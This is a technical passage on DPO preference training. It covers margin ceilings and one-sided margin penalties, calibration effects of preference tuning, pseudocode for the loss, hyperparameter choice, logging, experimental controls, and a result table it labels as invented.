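Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the first token, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The main settings were $M_0 = 3.8$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these settings, the ceiling for Mistral-7B is 3.8 when the reference model puts all its probability on one token, 2.8 when it splits it equally among about twenty, and never below 1.4. A pair whose margin exceeds the ceiling contributes no gradient.

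At a margin of 3.8, DPO's pair weight is already down to 0.02, so the ceiling removes only a small update. It should matter only when training repeats that update many times, and the results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before training.

| Passes through the data | Confident errors, DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, DPO (%) | Accuracy, with ceiling (%) |
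|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9 | 47.6 |

The paper's headline figure, a 35.3% reduction, comes from the eighth pass. After one pass, the ceiling had prevented only 39 errors (2.4%), and DPO itself had added 15. Unbounded margins are therefore a good explanation for the damage in long runs on little data, but they explain little of the tenfold or greater gap between base and tuned models.

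Other runs gave mixed results. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the ceiling reduced confident errors by 5.3% after one pass. After two passes, a LLaMA-3.1 model made 94 errors with the ceiling and 132 without it. With Qwen3-8B, DPO caused no runaway growth and the ceiling did not help.

Making the ceiling depend on uncertainty also seems to add little. In a pilot with 2,000 questions, DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the uncertainty-dependent ceiling produced between 138 and 143. A developer could start with the fixed version.

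### Losses that limit a positive margin

A one-sided penalty does not stop this growth, because it is zero once the policy ranks the pair correctly. A ceiling acts only on large positive margins. IPO's two-sided squared loss and soft targets go further and pull excessive margins back down.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) uses the difference between the two answers' quality ratings to set a soft target probability, instead of treating every label as certain. If the ratings imply that 88% of judges would prefer the better answer, the loss is lowest at a relative margin of 2. The table compares pair weights, with $\lambda = 0.5$ for the penalty. A negative weight means training reduces the margin.

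| Relative margin | DPO | DPO + one-sided penalty | DPO with a ceiling of 3.5 | Soft target of 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 3.95 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| +5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0 | −0.11 |

With Gemma 7B, soft targets raised the MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.53 on UltraFeedback, and from 6.49 to 7.23 on preferences derived from Reddit votes. Kim and colleagues also report less overfitting and better calibration. But the targets come from ratings of overall quality, so they limit the margin when two answers are rated about equally good, whether or not either is true.

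Another approach allows for prompts on which preferences are less certain. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, replace the relative margin in the DPO loss with

$$\frac{m - \tau k}{q}$$

where $k$ is how strongly the annotator preferred the answer, $\tau$ is a constant, and $q$ is a scale between 0.5 and 2 for each prompt. A small network learns $q$ before the main training, by comparing annotators' strength ratings with the margins of five auxiliary policies, each applied to prompts it was not trained on.

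A large $q$ reduces the weight the loss gives to errors. With $\tau k = 1$, doubling $q$ from 1 to 2 cuts the weight of a pair with a margin of −3 from 0.98 to 0.44. But it raises the weight at +5 from 0.02 to 0.06, because the stretched curve flattens at a larger margin. The method therefore corrects confident mistakes on uncertain prompts less strongly and lets correct margins there grow further, whereas a ceiling would limit that growth.

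The method improved judged quality. A version that also normalises by length won 68% of comparisons with DPO on 400 prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model as judge. These comparisons don't measure truthfulness. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that $q$ may reflect errors of the auxiliary policies as well as real uncertainty.

### Calibration before and after preference training

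Counting confident errors assesses a model only when its confidence is high. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

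*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why DPO does not necessarily produce calibrated answers. The loss fits the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, not the probability that an answer is correct. A policy could therefore predict judges' preferences perfectly and still be badly overconfident in its factual claims.

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of OLMo 2 7B on TriviaQA after each stage of fine-tuning. With average token probability as the model's implied confidence, the calibration error was 16.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6% after DPO and 21.2% after reinforcement learning. When the model was asked to state its confidence in words, the error fell from 30.0% to 22.7% and then to 20.5%. DPO thus made implied confidence less reliable but stated confidence more reliable, so anyone who says that preference training makes a model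 overconfident needs to specify which kind of confidence they mean.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that tuned models' stated confidence remained worse calibrated than that of base models, whatever the chat format.

The most useful evidence on how ranking accuracy relates to calibration comes from *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned four preference-trained models, which had calibration errors between 14% and 20% on multiple-choice questions, on 3,000 questions with the letters of the correct answers. They also measured each model's ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs.

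| Model | Calibration error before (%) | After (%) | Ranking accuracy before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 | 2.4 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 3.8 | 22.7 | 22.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.6 | 5.4 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 6.5 | 70.7 | 71.2 |

Calibration improved greatly while ranking accuracy hardly changed. Vicuna had by far the worst ranking accuracy, yet the lowest calibration error before the extra training. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and Xiao and colleagues chose these because they were badly calibrated (the official Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests). But the results are evidence against using ranking errors to measure unwarranted confidence.

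Xiao and colleagues suggest that preference training teaches a model to favour one answer too strongly, and that it then does the same on multiple-choice questions. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments test their remedy more than they test the explanation. The experiments do suggest that training directly on correct answers improves calibration more reliably than training on preferences.

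The tuned models may also retain usable information about their own uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in the internal activations of base models that tracks confidence, and used it to raise or lower their tuned versions' stated confidence. Tan and colleagues similarly recovered much of the base model's calibration with a linear map from the tuned model's final layer. Part of the problem may therefore be how the model expresses its uncertainty, which a penalty on how it ranks two stored answers does not address.

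Most benchmarks also encourage models to guess. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out, they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Preference labels could create the same incentive if judges prefer a confident guess to an honest refusal. A margin penalty would then push hardest on the pairs where the policy most strongly prefers the refusal.

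### Claims the evidence allows

No published trial appears to have counted confident errors with and without a one-sided margin penalty. Sun (2025) observed fewer negative rewards on stored pairs, which does not show whether the model's own answers were true. A developer can claim that the penalty puts more weight on badly misranked pairs and, after checking, that fewer pairs remain misranked. If those pairs contrast true answers with false ones, and someone has verified the labels, the developer can reasonably hope for some benefit on closely related questions.

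There is little reason to expect the penalty to help with facts the model doesn't know. It doesn't limit positive margins, and it might do harm by training the policy hardest to assert things it has never learned. Abstention pairs and a ceiling on positive margins address this problem more directly. The ceiling and the penalty act on different margins, so a developer could use both in one loss, but the combination is untested.

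## Setting up a run and judging the result

A margin penalty takes only a few lines of code. Whether it helps depends on how many pairs have large negative margins and how many of those pairs are labelled correctly. A developer should therefore look at the data before training.

### Inspecting the pairs

The first step is to run the reference model over the whole dataset and store each answer's log-probability. DPO uses them anyway, and Lambert notes that computing them in advance halves peak memory use. They also give each pair's absolute margin at the start of training.

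The relative margins should all be zero at this point. If they aren't, the code is scoring the policy and the reference model differently, perhaps because it formats their prompts differently or has left on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. To see a negative tail in the relative margin, the developer has to train with plain DPO first and compute the margins at a few saved checkpoints. The later comparison also requires this plain DPO run.

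A histogram of the negative margins shows whether the penalty would act on many moderate errors or a few extreme ones. The developer should then review about 100 of the pairs with the most negative margins and another 100 drawn at random from the remaining misranked pairs. Reviewers should see the two answers in random order, without the label, and choose the better one. If they reject 30 of the 100 labels in the most negative group, the true share of bad labels there is probably between 21% and 39%. If about half the labels look wrong, relabelling or removing those pairs is a better use of time than penalising the policy for not matching their labels.

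### The loss in code

The pseudocode below computes DPO with a capped quadratic penalty. The penalty is quadratic up to an error of `c` and linear beyond it, so a very large `c` removes the cap.

```
# log-probabilities are sums over each answer's tokens
gap     = logp_policy_preferred - logp_policy_rejected
ref_gap = logp_ref_preferred - logp_ref_rejected     # stored constants

m   = beta * (gap - ref_gap)      # relative margin
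dpo = -log_sigmoid(m)

g = m                             # absolute version: g = beta * gap
u = max(0, -g)                    # size of the error
penalty = u**2 if u <= c else 2*c*u - c**2

loss = mean(dpo + lam * penalty)
```

A stop-gradient treats a number as a constant when gradients are computed. Adding one in the wrong place changes the method without changing the printed loss. The table gives the slope of the loss for a single pair with a relative margin of −6, a lambda of 0.5 and no cap.

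| Stop-gradient | Slope with respect to $m$ | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7.00 | Quadratic margin penalty |
| On one factor of the square | −4.00 | Margin penalty at half strength |
| On `u` | −1.00 | Plain DPO |

All three versions print a loss of 24.0. With the stop-gradient on `u`, the logged penalty would still fall during training, because DPO corrects some pairs by itself. A developer should therefore check the slope on one artificial pair before starting a run.

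The library behind *DPO Trainer* can add several of its built-in losses together, but it has no built-in one-sided square loss. Its hinge loss has a target of 1 in reward units, so it can't serve as a linear penalty with a target of zero.

### Choosing lambda

A lambda from someone else's run is of little use, because the size of the penalty depends on beta. If training has moved a pair 60 nats in the wrong direction, a beta of 0.1 gives a relative margin of −6 and a penalty of 36 times lambda. A beta of 0.01 gives a relative margin of −0.6 and a penalty of 0.36 times lambda, a hundredth as much.

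Both settings are realistic. Thinking Machines, an AI company, recommends starting at 0.1 in its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes on one dataset. They got the best overall scores every time with 0.01, the lowest value they tried.

It is easier to choose the share $s$ of the total pair weight that should come from the penalty, and calculate lambda from that:

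$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)}{2\sum_i \max(0,-m_i)}$$

In the earlier batch of four pairs, with relative margins of +1, 0, −1 and −6, the DPO weights add up to 2.50 and the errors to 7. To give the penalty a one-third share, lambda has to be $0.5 \times 2.50/14$, or about 0.09. If beta were 0.01 and the shifts in nats were the same, that lambda would give the penalty a share of under 6%, and a one-third share would require a lambda of 0.77.

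The sums should cover a few thousand pairs, not one batch. For a penalty on the absolute margin, the reference model's log-probabilities are enough, with $\beta\Delta_\theta$ in place of $m$ in the lower sum. For a penalty on the relative margin, the sums have to be computed from a checkpoint of the plain DPO run.

One third is a reasonable upper limit for a first search. Yuan and colleagues reasoned similarly about their added supervised loss, and stopped their search at the weight that made this loss about as large as the DPO loss. Shares of 5%, 15% and 33% correspond to lambdas of about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09 in the example. The share will shrink as the policy corrects its errors. Raising lambda to keep it constant would be a mistake, because the pairs that stay misranked longest are the most likely to have bad labels.

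### Capping the slope and clipping the gradient

With a cap at $c$, the penalty adds at most $2\lambda c$ to a pair's weight. When $\lambda = 0.5$ and $c = 3$, the cap lowers the weight of a pair with a margin of −6 from 7 to 4, and that of a pair at −60 from 61 to 4.

You can use the histogram of negative margins to choose $c$, for example by taking the 95th percentile of their size. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) chooses a related constant this way, the target for the normalised gap between the two answers. It uses the 90th to 95th percentile of the gaps before training, or higher when a weaker reward model built the dataset, and reports that results change little within a reasonable range. Nobody appears to have tested the same rule for a cap on a penalty.

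Most training code also clips the gradient, but this does not replace a cap. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes the norm of the gradient over all parameters together and scales the whole gradient down if the norm exceeds a limit. An extreme pair that triggers clipping therefore also shrinks the contribution of every other pair in the batch.

For the same four pairs, assume that the margins have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, and that the clipping limit is the length of the plain DPO gradient. With a lambda of 0.5 and no cap, the batch gradient is 5.3 times the limit, so clipping divides each pair's contribution by 5.3. The pair at zero then contributes 19% of what it would under DPO. Even the pair at −1, which the penalty should help, contributes less than half of what it would under DPO. The pair at −6 still dominates, because clipping leaves the proportions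 within the batch unchanged. A cap avoids most of these effects because it acts on each pair separately.

*DPO Trainer* logs the gradient norm before clipping. If the norm exceeds the clipping limit on many more steps than in the plain DPO run, lambda or the cap is too high.

### What to log

Standard logs show the average relative margin and the share of pairs with a positive one. Neither shows what is happening in the negative tail. At every checkpoint, the developer should also record these figures on a fixed set of held-out pairs:

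- the share of misranked pairs, by relative and by absolute margin
- the mean and 95th percentile of the size of the negative margins
- the number of pairs that have changed from wrong to right since the start, and from right to wrong
- the average log-probability of the preferred answers and of the rejected answers
- the length of newly generated answers
- scores on tasks unrelated to the preference data

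The mean of the negative margins can fall even when the policy improves. If two pairs have margins of −1 and −6, and training corrects the first and leaves the second unchanged, the mean goes from −3.5 to −6. Averaging $\max(0,-m)$ over all pairs avoids this. Corrections and new errors also need separate counts, because a drop in misranked pairs from 400 to 370 could mean 30 corrections and no new errors, or 130 corrections and 100 new errors.

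Some fall in the preferred answers' log-probability is normal. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, compared many checkpoints and found that the win rate first rose as this log-probability fell, then declined as it fell further. They therefore added a penalty that starts only after the preferred answer has lost more than a set budget of $\delta$ nats:

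$$\lambda_b \max\big(0,\ -s(y_w) - \delta\big)$$

For the unrelated tasks, Lambert recommends tests whose scores rarely change with training, such as the knowledge test MMLU. Repeated evaluations of the same model gave a standard deviation of 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on the science test GPQA, so a one-point drop is much less likely to be noise on MMLU. A drop of 10 to 20 points on a stable test usually means that something in the setup is broken.

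| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The penalty stays near zero | Training introduces few errors in the relative margin | Penalise the absolute margin, or drop the penalty |
| The tail shrinks on training pairs but not on held-out pairs | The policy is memorising labels | Reread the worst pairs; train for fewer passes |
| Many pairs change from right to wrong | A few extreme pairs dominate the updates | Lower the cap, then lambda |
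| Preferred answers lose far more probability than under DPO | Larger pair weights are adding to likelihood displacement | Lower lambda, or add the budgeted penalty |
| Answers get longer and only the raw win rate rises | The labels or the gate favour long answers | Average the gate over tokens; balance lengths in the data |
| Scores on unrelated tasks fall | The policy has moved too far from the reference model | Use an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate |

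### Controls that isolate the penalty

The most important control is plain DPO with its own search over learning rate and beta. In Mahadik and colleagues' runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, the best setting beat the worst by about 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's total improvement over its starting model was 176 points. They trained each setting only once, so chance may explain part of the gap, but a badly tuned baseline could clearly make a useless penalty look good.

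Beta needs particular care because it changes how much severe errors count even without a penalty. Fan and colleagues point out that raising beta in SimPO strengthens the gradient on badly misranked pairs and weakens it on pairs the policy ranks correctly by a wide margin. The same holds for DPO, where raising beta from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the gradient by 15 on a pair the policy misranks by 60 nats and divides it by 14 on a pair it ranks correctly by 60 nats. A higher beta may therefore achieve some of what a penalty seems to achieve.

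*Pre-DPO* (2025) gives an example of a fair search, trying seven values of beta from 0.005 to 1.0 at one learning rate, then four more learning rates with the two best values. Mahadik and colleagues found that short runs can narrow the choice of settings. After about 30% of training, the correlation between the current and final rankings of settings was 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Short runs may be less useful for judging a penalty on the relative margin, because the margin's negative tail takes time to develop.

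The other controls change one feature of the penalty at a time. The constant control multiplies the DPO loss of misranked pairs by a fixed factor, because adding a constant to the loss would not change its gradient. Each run should get the same total extra weight, or the comparison will mix the effect of the penalty's shape with that of its strength. The constants in the table give the extra weight a one-third share in the four-pair batch.

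| Run | Added to the DPO loss | Constant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic penalty | $\lambda\max(0,-m)^2$ | 0.09 | – |
| Linear penalty | $\lambda\max(0,-m)$ | 0.62 | Should the extra weight grow with the error? |
| Constant factor | $k$ times the DPO loss, if $m<0$ | 0.72 | Is the gate enough by itself? |
| No gate | $\lambda m^2$ | 0.08 | Does the penalty need to be one-sided? |

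Without the gate, the quadratic penalty also pulls correct margins back towards zero. With the constant in the table, a pair's margin would settle at about 1.3. If the ungated run does as well as the gated one, the benefit probably comes from restraining the policy in general, not from correcting its mistakes.

Every run needs several seeds, probably more than most papers use. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared plain DPO with 19 alternative losses by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, using five seeds and default settings for each loss. None of the alternatives beat DPO by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons, though IPO scored 2.6 points higher and the hinge loss 0.1 points higher.

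This is a useful warning against trusting small gains, but it doesn't show that there are none. Li's DPO scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. With that spread, five seeds per method would reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, even in a single comparison. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 20 seeds per method, so Li's estimate that five seeds can detect a one-point effect is too optimistic.

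Li also found that the training seed had never reached the component that shuffles the data, so supposedly different runs were identical. Twelve of the 20 loss functions still produced exactly the same final loss under all five seeds, so it is unclear what the spread in their scores measures. Before repeating runs with different seeds, a developer should confirm that two seeds produce different training curves.

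### Why loss and margins cannot show success

Training loss can't be compared between runs, because it includes the penalty and depends on both lambda and beta. Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing settings, even for plain DPO. Mahadik and colleagues measured how far the setting with the lowest validation loss fell short of the best one, on a scale where 0 is the best setting and 1 the worst. On chat benchmarks the average shortfall was 0.62, and for the smallest model the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) explains that DPO loss and win rate are different quantities, so a policy can have a lower loss than another and also a lower win rate.

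A simpler flaw of the average margin is that it can rise even when training corrects no mistakes. In the four-pair batch, the average is −1.5. If training raises the first pair's margin from +1 to +9 and leaves the others unchanged, the average becomes +0.5.

A fall in misranked held-out pairs shows that the penalty is having its immediate intended effect, but the policy may still write worse answers, as happened in Chen, Malladi and colleagues' Pythia run. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports the same pattern for DPO on held-out pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar over-optimisation with DPO, IPO and SLiC at three model sizes, so changing the shape of the loss is unlikely to prevent it.

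The final judgement therefore has to rest on newly written answers, with win rates corrected for the judge's bias toward length. AlpacaEval 2.0 makes this correction by fitting a logistic regression that separates the effect of length from that of quality, then calculating the win rate as if the two answers were equally long (*SP^2DPO*, 2026). In Sun's trial with Llama, the correction cut the penalty's lead over DPO from 8.1 points to 4.5.

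A second judge can score the same stored answers, as *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) did, so this further check takes little extra work. Mahadik and colleagues' two judges ranked settings very similarly for models with 1.7 billion parameters or more, but disagreed for the 0.6-billion model. Testing the penalty on a very small model is therefore risky. The developer should also choose lambda on one set of prompts and report results on another.

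### Reading a result table

All the numbers in this table are invented. The example uses a penalty on the absolute margin, with five seeds per run and 1,000 held-out pairs. The starting model misranks 450 of those pairs. "Average error" is the mean of $\max(0,-\Delta_\theta)$ over all pairs. The win rates are against the starting model, and the ± figures are standard deviations across seeds.

| Run (invented data) | Corrected / newly wrong | Misranked (%) | Average error (nats) | Change in preferred log-probability | Answer length (tokens) | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Unrelated tasks (%) |
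|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, retuned | 60 / 20 | 41.0 | 17 | −14 | 410 | 64.5 | 62.0 ± 1.2 | 58.3 |
| Constant factor | 95 / 30 | 38.5 | 15 | −17 | 415 | 66.6 | 63.9 ± 1.1 | 58.2 |
| Linear | 100 / 32 | 38.2 | 15 | −17 | 418 | 67.0 | 64.1 ± 1.3 | 58.2 |
| Quadratic | 130 / 75 | 39.5 | 11 | −29 | 475 | 70.1 | 63.8 ± 1.4 | 57.1 |
| Quadratic, no gate | 125 / 95 | 42.0 | 14 | −12 | 400 | 63.0 | 61.5 ± 1.2 | 58.4 |

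The quadratic penalty beats DPO by 5.6 points in raw win rate, but its answers are 16% longer, and correcting for length reduces the lead to 1.8 points. With five seeds, the 95% interval for the corrected lead is about −0.1 to 3.7, so the gain could be zero.

The quadratic penalty reduced the largest errors, since its average error is the lowest. But it caused 75 correctly ranked pairs to be ranked incorrectly, compared with 20 under DPO, and the preferred answers lost twice as much probability. Scores on unrelated tasks also dropped by 1.2 points, which is another sign that the penalty was too strong.

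The three gated runs are within 0.3 points of one another on the length-controlled win rate, so squaring the error did not visibly improve it. The gate may have helped, because all three runs scored about two points above both DPO and the ungated run, though the uncertainty is almost as large as the difference. Based on these results, a developer would do best to continue with the linear penalty or the constant factor and run more seeds. Any further trial of the quadratic version should use a cap and a smaller lambda.
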